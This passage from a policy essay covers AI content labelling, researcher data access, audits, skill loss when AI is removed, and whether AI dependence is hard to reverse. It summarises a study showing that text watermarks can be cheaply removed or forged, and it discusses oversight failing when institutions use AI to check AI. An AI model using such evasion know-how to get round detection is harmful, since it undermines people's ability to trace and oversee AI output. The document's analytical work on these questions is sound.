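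Drinking water in Massachusetts met all these conditions. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to report contaminants and breaches of safety standards to their customers every year, and larger suppliers had to mail them the report. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 suppliers and estimated that the mailing requirement cut serious health violations among the larger ones by 40% to 57%. The suppliers already tested their water and knew how to treat it better, regulators could penalise them, and most households couldn't switch to another supplier, so disclosure led suppliers to correct problems.

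A more famous success has not held up. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that when Los Angeles restaurants had to display hygiene grades, hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found the same apparent fall in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A huge salmonella outbreak had hit the whole region just before the grades began.

### Labels on AI-made content

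Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to AI, and companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must add a mark that software can detect. Publishers must visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026). Amendments made in 2026 gave companies until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks to systems already on the market, according to *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (Loyens & Loeff, 2026).

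The EU rules don't require a visible label on text if someone has reviewed its substance and a publisher takes responsibility for it, so many newspapers will probably be exempt. Russell and colleagues, who estimated AI's share of American news in 2025, checked 100 articles that their detector had flagged, and only five disclosed any use of AI. The rules also don't require labels on material made before August 2026, so much of the AI text already in archives will stay unmarked.

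When people do see labels, the effects vary. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing, even if it was true or a human had written it. Labelling a headline false had three times the effect. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and telling readers that AI had written them made no significant difference. A label may matter less for an argument than for a bare headline because readers can judge the argument by its content.

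Incomplete labelling can also mislead. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that people were more likely to believe false headlines without warnings when other false headlines carried them. If readers learn to expect a label on AI text, they may similarly assume that a person wrote any text without one.

The machine-readable marks could matter more to librarians and researchers than to ordinary readers. One common text watermark uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half at each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can count the favoured words. A 200-word passage by a human should contain about 100 of them, and fewer than one in 50,000 such passages would contain 130 or more by chance. In a 20-word passage, the same proportion would appear by chance about 13% of the time. If someone rewrote three-quarters of a 200-word watermarked passage that had 130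 favoured words, the count would drop to about 108, which roughly one in seven human passages of that length would reach.

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) showed that an attacker could spend less than $50 to learn enough about some leading watermarks to remove or forge them more than 80% of the time. People who run open models on their own computers can leave the watermark out. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts reject some writers' claim that watermarking makes AI prose worse. In a test on nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini, users rated watermarked and ordinary text about equally.

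Detectors that look for the style of AI writing don't need a key, and the best have improved. Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested several on nearly 2,000 human passages and AI versions of them. Pangram, a commercial detector, made almost no mistakes on medium and long passages, while an open-source detector mislabeled a large share of the human writing as AI. Russell and colleagues used Pangram, which makes their estimate more credible. A reliable detector still can't show whether a passage is correct.

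### Summaries of training data

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. In the Commission's template, large developers are asked to name the 10% of scraped web domains from which they took the most content.

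A buyer who wants a second supplier as a safeguard against errors could use these lists to choose a model trained on different sites. But the summaries don't show how much each site influenced the model's answers, and they leave out the pages that an AI answer service looks up when someone asks a question. They also come too late for a publisher that objects, because the developer has already trained the model and can't easily remove one newspaper's material from it.

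The Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026, a year after the duty began. Later that month, its AI Office took its first formal step by sending questions to more than 30 companies that had published no summary and had not taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq dates these requests to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and says that until then the office had been very cooperative with developers.

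### Access for outside researchers

Google can measure whether AI answers keep readers away from news sites, but outsiders mostly can't. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, gives researchers rights to data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, while Article 40(4) covers internal data, which researchers must apply for through a national regulator (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

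The right to internal data took effect in October 2025, 20 months late. That week the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch asked how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI Overview, according to its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*. Publishers lack almost exactly this data.

Most of the largest services have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator must assess such applications and send the company a formal request. The company can then ask for changes, and the two sides may go to mediation. The law firm Matheson reported in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) that the Irish regulator had not yet used this power. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (September 2026) that AlgorithmWatch was already using its access, but they gave no findings.

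Researchers have had trouble getting even public data. The social network X accepted only 4.7% of their requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. According to *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org, the decision treats a wait of more than two months as an unlawful delay and lets eligible researchers collect public data automatically without X's permission.

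In February 2026, a Berlin court also ordered X to give one group free access for research on the upcoming Hungarian elections. Researchers elsewhere could use this precedent, because the court held that they may sue in their own country. The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because it had waited too long to sue.

In July the Commission accepted X's plan to improve. The EU's board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, and X got six months to carry it out before an audit (The Brussels Times, *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*). In *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, Samuel (2026) suspects that X may only want to avoid daily penalties. So a year after the fine, nobody could say whether the fine had worked.

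ChatGPT will come under these rules in January 2027. The Commission designated it a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, because about 159 million people in the EU use its search function each month. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that many conversations never involve a web search, and it is unclear how far the rules cover those. The right to public data may also be less useful for studying ChatGPT than for studying a social network, since ChatGPT normally shows an answer only to the person who asked. To learn what it tells different people about the same election, researchers would need internal records or volunteers willing to share their conversations.

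Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, argues that platform data, even with better access, can show what a system did but not how it affected people. Records might show that a million users read a wrong answer, but not how many believed it or had stopped checking other sources. Enforcement cases also take one to three years, by which time the company may have changed the system.

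### Audits of developers

The DSA makes the largest services pay for an independent audit every year. According to Stravato Emes, TikTok's auditors could not verify whether the company had changed its systems during the audit period. This problem would be worse for an AI service whose developer replaces the model every few months.

The AI Act relies more on developers' own testing. In an open letter, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' self-declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission is building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, and in extreme cases it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal (etailment, 2026, *EU-Kommission*). By late November, the Commission was still collecting information, including further details from OpenAI and Anthropic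 about safety incidents.

Using the stronger powers could be politically risky. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Withdrawing a model that hospitals and ministries use every day would be harder still, and the threat to do so becomes less credible as they grow more dependent on it.

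The AI Act's rules for the most advanced models concern dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A model could pass every test for these dangers while the institutions using it lost the ability to work without it. The DSA comes closer to addressing influence over knowledge, because the risks that services must assess include harm to media pluralism and civic debate.

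Audit requirements can be weakened before they become law, as happened in California. A 2024 bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. The state's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require an audit.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools to choose staff to commission an annual bias audit and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation. The city found one problem when it examined 32 companies, but the state comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible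 problems at the same companies.

### Measurements that would reveal entrenchment early

These rules mostly describe AI systems. To find out whether a society could still change course, someone would have to measure the people and institutions around them. Three measurements would help:

| Measurement | How to take it | Nearest legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions with no non-AI check | Examine a random sample of cases | Human oversight of high-risk AI in the EU, from December 2027 |
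| Time needed to resume manual work | Switch the AI off for a day and count the backlog | Continuity tests for EU financial firms |
| Independent sources still operating | Count outlets that do their own reporting, by district and subject | EU monitoring of media pluralism |

None of these laws requires anyone to publish the measurement. A bank might pass a continuity test by switching to a second AI supplier, which would not show that its staff could do the work. Some public bodies and companies will also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The 2026 amendments postponed this duty to 2 December 2027, and the Commission is consulting on the assessment form until 15 January. The law requires the assessment to cover how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong, but not how long the organisation would need before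 it could manage without the system, though adding that question would take very little work.

The measurements needn't be expensive. A benefits agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year could examine 400 at random and estimate, to within about five percentage points, what share were made without an independent check. It would have to define a check strictly, because an officer who approves a recommendation after four seconds has probably not checked it. The agency could also plant some errors in the AI's output and count how many its staff catch.

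Such figures could reveal dependence earlier than a count of mistakes would. In the knowledge-collapse model of Acemoglu and colleagues, people put less effort into learning as soon as AI improves, but the stock of knowledge declines over many periods. An agency's decisions might likewise stay good for years after its staff had stopped practising. The figures would ease Collingridge's information problem a little, since they can show dependence before anyone knows what harm it will do. They wouldn't show whether the dependence was worth having. A long recovery time might be acceptable for translating leaflets but not for deciding who gets emergency housing.

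### Disclosure in place of action

Critics object that transparency rules let governments appear to act without changing anything. Publishing a long report costs a company less than changing its product, and readers rarely have time to study the report. Disclosure can even make conduct worse. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to reveal this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

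The objection is persuasive where a label is the whole remedy, but weaker where disclosure lets someone use an existing power. If the Post Office had disclosed the known faults in Horizon, this would have helped defendants in court, where judges could have stopped a prosecution. The Commission could fine X for shutting researchers out, and did not first have to prove what X's systems had done to public debate.

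Governments could also decide, before a figure is reported, what they will do if it crosses a certain limit. A law might say, for example, that an agency unable to resume four-fifths of its manual work within a week may not give AI any new tasks until it can. Officials would have to justify an exception instead of finding the will to intervene. Choosing the limit would be difficult because nobody knows where a tipping point lies. If it were too strict, agencies would pay people to practise skills they might never need, and if it were too loose, it would take effect only after the experienced staff had left.

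## Keeping people and institutions able to work without AI

A rule that limits an agency's use of AI will achieve little if nobody there can still do the work without it. Researchers have begun to test what people, mainly doctors, students and programmers, can do once they lose access to AI. The results are mixed, partly because some of these people once had the skill and others had never acquired it.

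### Doctors with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 and, for a trial, switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The margin of error for this fall is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

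Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused without it. But the clinics also became much busier, with colonoscopies rising from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Hurried doctors may miss more, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, less often than before they had it. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number doctors found per examination did not change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against blaming AI alone.

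A Norwegian trial is closer to restoration, because its doctors stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often each group found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

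| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after having AI than before. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Those doctors also gained nothing from AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it.

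Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They did not observe a decline followed by a recovery in their own trial, so this remains a guess. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after their hospital introduced it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, called it a "reassuring signal", though doctors may have improved over the three years for other reasons.

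### Students who never learned the skill

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. After a maths lesson, some pupils practised with their books and notes, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version that teachers had set up to guide them. All of them then took an exam without help. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the book group during practice but 17% lower in the exam. According to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), giving hints instead of answers largely removed this harm.

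These pupils had missed a chance to acquire a skill, which is harder to put right than losing one because they had nothing to fall back on. The exam came straight after practice, so the trial can't show whether they caught up later. *PAUSE* (2026) cites longer-term evidence from 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI could solve for them, and they did worse on later questions they answered under supervision.

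By contrast, in a more recent experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on a test they took unaided straight afterwards, and part of the gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who let it write for them, which suggests that how students use AI matters more than whether they have it.

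*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of what happens when people stop using AI, but it is also one of the weakest. It recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. In a final session, 18 of them swapped conditions, so that former ChatGPT users wrote unaided. Their brain connectivity stayed weaker than that of people who had written unaided from the start. The researchers called this "cognitive debt".

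Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the original study needed about 159 participants. They also found that it reports opposite results in two places for how accurately people quoted their own essays in the final session. That session reused earlier essay topics but had no group that kept the same tool, so the study can't separate the effect of switching tools from that of a familiar topic. Weaker brain connectivity might also reflect lower motivation or a different strategy. The study gives little reason to think that writing a few essays with ChatGPT damages anyone's ability to write.

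### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians regained access late that month. This let economists use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare Italian programmers with others in Europe.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that, after Italy banned ChatGPT, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation put out about half as many releases (finished versions of programs) for two working days. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used a larger sample of over 36,000 users and broader measures of output, and found no significant overall change in the first four working days. Programmers with newer accounts produced slightly more, perhaps because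 they no longer had to find and fix ChatGPT's mistakes. Those with older accounts resolved fewer reported problems.

Four days may have been too short to detect a loss. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the whole ban. They estimated that the ban reduced programmers' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. The drop in new languages suggests that these programmers had used ChatGPT to learn, which complicates the idea that AI simply erodes skill.

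Many Italians also got around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, rose sharply on the first working day, and about 9% more people used hard-to-block connections to Tor, an anonymity network, that week. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programmers, remained available throughout. The ban therefore tested the loss of one popular service, and it came only four months after ChatGPT's launch, when almost every programmer had learned to work without it. A similar ban in late 2026 would affect people who had used AI throughout their careers, and companies whose software agents wrote much of the code.

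### How quickly skill returns

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in 1885 by memorising lists of syllables, waiting until he had forgotten them and learning them again. The loss before relearning can still be large. The psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined results from 53 articles on skills that people had stopped practising. After more than a year without practice, the average person performed worse than about 92% of people would have just after training.

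Some parts of a skill fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely did so. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. This is worrying because knowledge work consists mostly of mental tasks like these. A lawyer who has relied on AI for years may find it harder to judge which cases to look for, even if they still know how to look them up.

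Recovery also depends on finding someone to teach the skill. In the 2000s, the US Navy stopped training its officers to navigate by the stars. It began to bring the training back in 2011, partly because an enemy can jam satellite signals. Bringing it back was fairly easy because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject. If every academy had dropped it, and the gap had lasted forty years instead of about five, the Navy would have had to learn it from books.

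### Training and examinations without AI

The most direct safeguard is to require people to show they can do a task unaided before they do it with AI. A medical authority could require a minimum number of unassisted colonoscopies, and a university could examine students in a supervised room. Such exams also give students a reason to learn when AI can do their coursework. In the knowledge-collapse model, this incentive matters most when people's effort falls steeply as the reward for learning shrinks.

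Training doctors without AI may harm some patients. In the Norwegian trial, AI helped the less experienced doctors find polyps in about eight more patients out of every hundred. A hospital that kept AI from its trainees would miss some of those polyps while the rule applied. It could miss fewer by setting the software to mark overlooked polyps only after a trainee had examined a stretch of bowel. The trainee would still have to search for herself, much as the pupils who received hints still had to solve the problem.

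For universities, testing students without AI mainly takes staff time. A 20-minute oral examination for each of 300 students takes 100 staff hours, or 200 if two examiners attend. A department that is short of money will be tempted to return to coursework, especially if its graduates look just as capable to employers who let them use AI. Employers also have a reason to neglect training, because a trainee who spends a year learning to work without AI can take the skill to a competitor.

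### What airlines learned about practice

People can lose a skill they don't practice, even if they once passed an examination in it. Airlines have long experience with this problem. Autopilots fly most of a typical flight, usually more smoothly than a person would, but they can disconnect when a sensor fails, leaving the pilots to take over when flying is hardest. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The crew did not recover, and all 228 people on board died.

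In January 2013, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. This costs little because the flights are already taking place. But airlines could easily ignore the advice, and three years later the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand. Airlines have reasons to discourage hand-flying. It adds to the crew's workload, and a pilot who lets the aircraft drift has to explain the recorded deviation to a manager. After an Asiana Airlines jet crashed while landing in San Francisco in July 2013, killing three people, investigators found that the company's policy had promoted full use of automation and not encouraged manual flying.

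Ordinary flights also offer practice only in easy conditions. Pilots can't rehearse a high-altitude stall with passengers on board, so they have to practice in simulators. In November 2013, the FAA required airlines to train pilots to recover from stalls, fly by hand at low speed and cope with unreliable speed readings, and gave them about five years to comply. It estimated the cost at between $274 million and $354 million and the benefit at $689 million. The airlines paid, and presumably passed some of the cost on to passengers. Because every American airline had to comply, none could undercut the others by skipping the training.

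An office could practise working without AI with less lost output. Suppose each officer at a housing agency decides 20 cases a day with AI and 10 without it. If each officer works without AI for one day in 20, the agency completes 2.5% fewer cases. However much faster AI made the officers, the loss could not exceed 5%, the share of days they spent practising. The agency should choose the days at random and should not let officers save difficult cases for the next day.

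The Polish colonoscopy results are a reason for caution about this plan. After AI arrived, the doctors still did almost half their examinations without it, which is far more practice than one day in 20 would give, yet their detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, it probably did so more by reducing the doctors' attention than by depriving them of practice. Airlines also test their pilots in simulators, and pilots who fail cannot fly passengers until they pass. If an office practises working without AI but doesn't measure the results, its staff may only get used to doing the work badly.

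### Keeping records and experienced staff

Institutions also need records that people can use and enough people to use them. In May 2021 ransomware shut down the computers of Ireland's health service. Hospitals went back to pen and paper and cancelled many appointments, and recovering nearly all the systems took about four months. Doctors and nurses still knew how to treat patients, but they lacked easy access to scans, test results and appointment lists. Hospitals can partly protect that access by keeping offline copies. This was a general computer failure, but an institution that keeps its working knowledge inside an AI system could lose that knowledge in the same way.

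Written records are often not enough. In the 2000s the American agency that maintains nuclear weapons needed to make more of a classified material called Fogbank, which it had last produced in the 1980s. It had kept few records of how to make it, and almost everyone who knew had retired or left. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office estimated that this delayed the work by about a year and cost nearly $70 million. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that even after engineers had rebuilt the process, the new material did not match the old, because the original had depended on an impurity that modern cleaning removed. The records did not mention the impurity's role because the people who made the original material had not known about it.

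Teams that use AI to write software may have the same problem. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes how Storey, a software researcher, uses the term "cognitive debt" for a team's fading shared understanding of its own system. Every member might still be a good programmer, yet none could explain why the system works as it does. An organisation could guard against this by having one engineer explain each important part to another before the team accepts it. This slows the work, so a team with a deadline is likely to stop doing it.

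Staff are the most expensive part of keeping the ability to work without AI. If the housing agency used AI to cut its staff from 200 to 100 while deciding the same number of cases, the remaining officers would get through only half the caseload during an outage, even if none of them had lost any skill. Keeping the other 100 on the payroll would cancel most of the savings the agency bought the AI to get. A finance ministry looking for cuts will see idle staff as waste in every year without an outage. A cheaper plan is to decide in advance which half of the cases can wait, and to pay some retired officers a small retainer to return in an emergency. The retainer works only while those officers remember the job and the law hasn't changed much.

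### Exit plans and approvals that expire

An institution can also prepare to leave a system when it buys one. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical functions. They must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service to another supplier or bring it back in-house. In the United States, the White House told federal agencies in an April 2025 memorandum that when they buy AI, they should include protections against lock-in, such as the right to move their data and models.

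These protections raise the buyer's price or take up its staff's time. The Data Act's switching rules lower the cost of moving between cloud suppliers in Europe, but no supplier can promise to provide the people a buyer would need to stop using AI. The exit plan should therefore state who would do the work, how long they would take to start and which cases they would handle first. The buyer should also rehearse the plan, because an auditor who reads only the contract would not notice if it named a department that closed two years ago. Rehearsals are easy to cut because cancelling one saves money this year and leaves the risk to the manager's successor.

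A government could go further and let an agency's permission to use AI for a task expire after, say, three years, unless the agency passed a test of its ability to do the task without AI. But an agency that failed might have nobody to take over from the AI, in which case ministers would renew the permission anyway. English printers didn't have this problem when press licensing expired in 1695, because they could carry on printing without a licence. A smaller penalty would be more credible, such as letting the agency keep its AI for another year but making it spend part of the savings on training.

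Renewals also cost money. Beginning in 1976, thirty-six American states passed "sunset" laws under which public agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. By 1990 about a dozen of those states had repealed or suspended the laws, according to a survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney. Legislators had found that the reviews took a lot of time and led to the closure of few important agencies. A government that put an expiry date on every chatbot would probably find the same. It would do better to reserve expiry dates for a few dozen systems that decide important matters, such as who gets benefits, bail or surgery.

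### Which skills are worth keeping

Most obsolete skills are not worth preserving. Few people can now use a slide rule or take shorthand, and hardly anyone suffers for it. Ellington (2003), who combined 54 studies, found that using calculators in lessons did not hold back pupils' mathematical skills, even on tests taken without them, although many parents and teachers had feared that calculators would ruin children's arithmetic. If AI does a task better than people, those served on days when staff practise without it also get a worse service.

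An open AI model kept on an agency's own computers may be a much cheaper backup than staff trained to work without AI. It would cover most outages, because it would keep working if the main system's supplier failed or withdrew. It would help little if the agency had stopped using its main system because of mistakes that the backup also made.

One way to choose is to ask how likely an interruption would have to be for practice to pay for itself. The figures below are invented for the housing agency, whose payroll is £6 million, so that losing 2.5% of its work to practice costs about £150,000 a year:

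| | Emergency housing decisions | Translating leaflets |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of practice | £150,000 | £10,000 |
| Harm for each day without the service | £200,000 | £1,000 |
| Days of interruption that practice would save | 95 | 20 |
| Yearly chance at which practice pays | 0.8% | 50% |

The last row is the cost of practice divided by the harm it would prevent in one interruption. The agency should keep practising housing decisions unless it is confident that long interruptions will happen less often than about once in 125 years. It should practise translation only if it expects an interruption at least once every two years. Both decisions are clear even though nobody can estimate these chances precisely.

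The calculation leaves out the everyday benefit of having people who can catch AI's mistakes. An officer who can still decide a housing case is more likely to notice when the AI has decided one wrongly, whereas knowing how to use a slide rule doesn't make a clerk's calculator any safer. The skills needed to check AI are therefore worth keeping even if the system never fails completely. This benefit will shrink as AI makes fewer mistakes, although the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

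It also treats each agency separately. The estimate of 20 days for leaflets depends on the agency being able to hire freelance translators quickly. If every other agency counts on the same thing and stops paying translators, many will leave the profession, and the 20 days could become two years. No single agency has much reason to prevent this, so a government would have to pay for a shared reserve, such as a small translation service that trains newcomers and takes on work from all government departments.

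## Whether AI would be harder to reverse than earlier technologies

A government that keeps a reserve of translators assumes it will notice when it needs them and still be free to use them. There are four arguments that AI would be harder to reverse than earlier technologies: institutions would use AI to judge AI, people would adopt it faster than legislators could respond, anyone who gave it up would lose to rivals who kept it, and advanced systems could keep an institution's goals fixed for longer than any human regime has lasted.

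### Judging AI with AI

Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to decide claims and, because appeals arrive faster than its staff can read them, to summarise appeals. When ministers order a review, the reviewers also use AI to go through the files. The agency could miss a serious fault if it relies on AI for the checks as well as the work, the checking system tends to miss the same faults as the system it checks, and nobody outside the agency keeps a separate record of what happened to claimants. The second condition is plausible because different companies' models often choose the same wrong answer. The other two depend on how the agency is run.

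In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, which he labels speculative fiction, Gooen (2025) imagines this happening to a whole population. In his 2028, Americans of different politics each use a reasoning system that suits their views. One system is more accurate than the rest, but few people care, and a rival has become very good at making its own users distrust the accurate one. The systems bet against one another, and at first the most accurate system wins. Then the others come to agree with it about precise, near-term facts and disagree only about claims that no bet can settle. Most people end up permanently committed to their chosen system.

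The story is not evidence, but it suggests that errors are harder to correct when users accept no test that would reveal them. A service that gives the wrong train times will lose users within days, but one that gives a slanted account of why a war began may never face such a test.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that AI will spread and be governed much as electricity and the internet were. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reply that better AI also makes deception easier to detect. People who check a system can examine its internals and add further safeguards after it, so if one defence misses an error, another may catch it. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that even unreliable AI is useful for finding errors. A doctor who has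 already reached a diagnosis loses little by asking a chatbot for a second opinion, and it may mention something she missed.

Experiments suggest that this depends on how people use the tool. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people talked with a version of GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna and colleagues, 2024), people saw ChatGPT's verdicts on news headlines. ChatGPT recognised 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less.

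The researchers in both experiments could determine the right answer without the chatbot, but an agency that had handed all its checking to AI could not. Events such as a bridge collapsing or a patient getting worse would still reveal many mistakes, just as defaults exposed the inflated credit ratings. The argument is most persuasive for history, politics and other subjects where such events are unlikely.

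### Adoption that outruns law

The argument about speed also has three premises: people start relying on AI within months, laws take years, and reliance makes a late law much more expensive to carry out.

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that AI is spreading unusually fast. They distinguish deployment, when a company makes a new capability available, from diffusion, when people reorganise their work around it. A company can deploy a model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. But they report in their guide that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but people used it for at most 3.5% of working hours. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to clearly raise productivity,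 because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings, training and management around it.

Those AI figures are old, but newer ones also suggest that companies change slowly. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

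Other writers reject Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

The comparison with electric factories fits organisations, which have to retrain staff and rebuild procedures, but not individual readers. A reader who finds an AI summary above her search results has nothing to reorganise, and she can stop visiting the original sources without deciding to. AI may therefore spread slowly through the production of knowledge and quickly through its distribution.

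Slow adoption also helps only if regulation moves faster than AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow regulation is a problem even if AI spreads no faster than it does now. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe American government as "hobbled by decades of accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism". They also compare transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, investigators can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how social media has affected its users, and regulators have been slow to act. Harm to public knowledge would be more like the harm from social media.

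The third premise, that delay makes change expensive, is weaker than it looks, because AI suppliers do not stay ahead for long. On Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead on 7 September 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 had passed them both by the end of the month. AI also reduces the work of moving between systems. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025) describes 39 migrations inside the company over a year, in which a language model generated about three-quarters of the code changes. The developers estimated that it halved the time they needed. Google was reporting on its own product, and the estimate had no comparison group, but it is believable that the model saved time.

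However, cheaper migration would have solved only part of the Pentagon's problem. It also helps only with changing suppliers, not with restoration.

### Losing to those who keep using it

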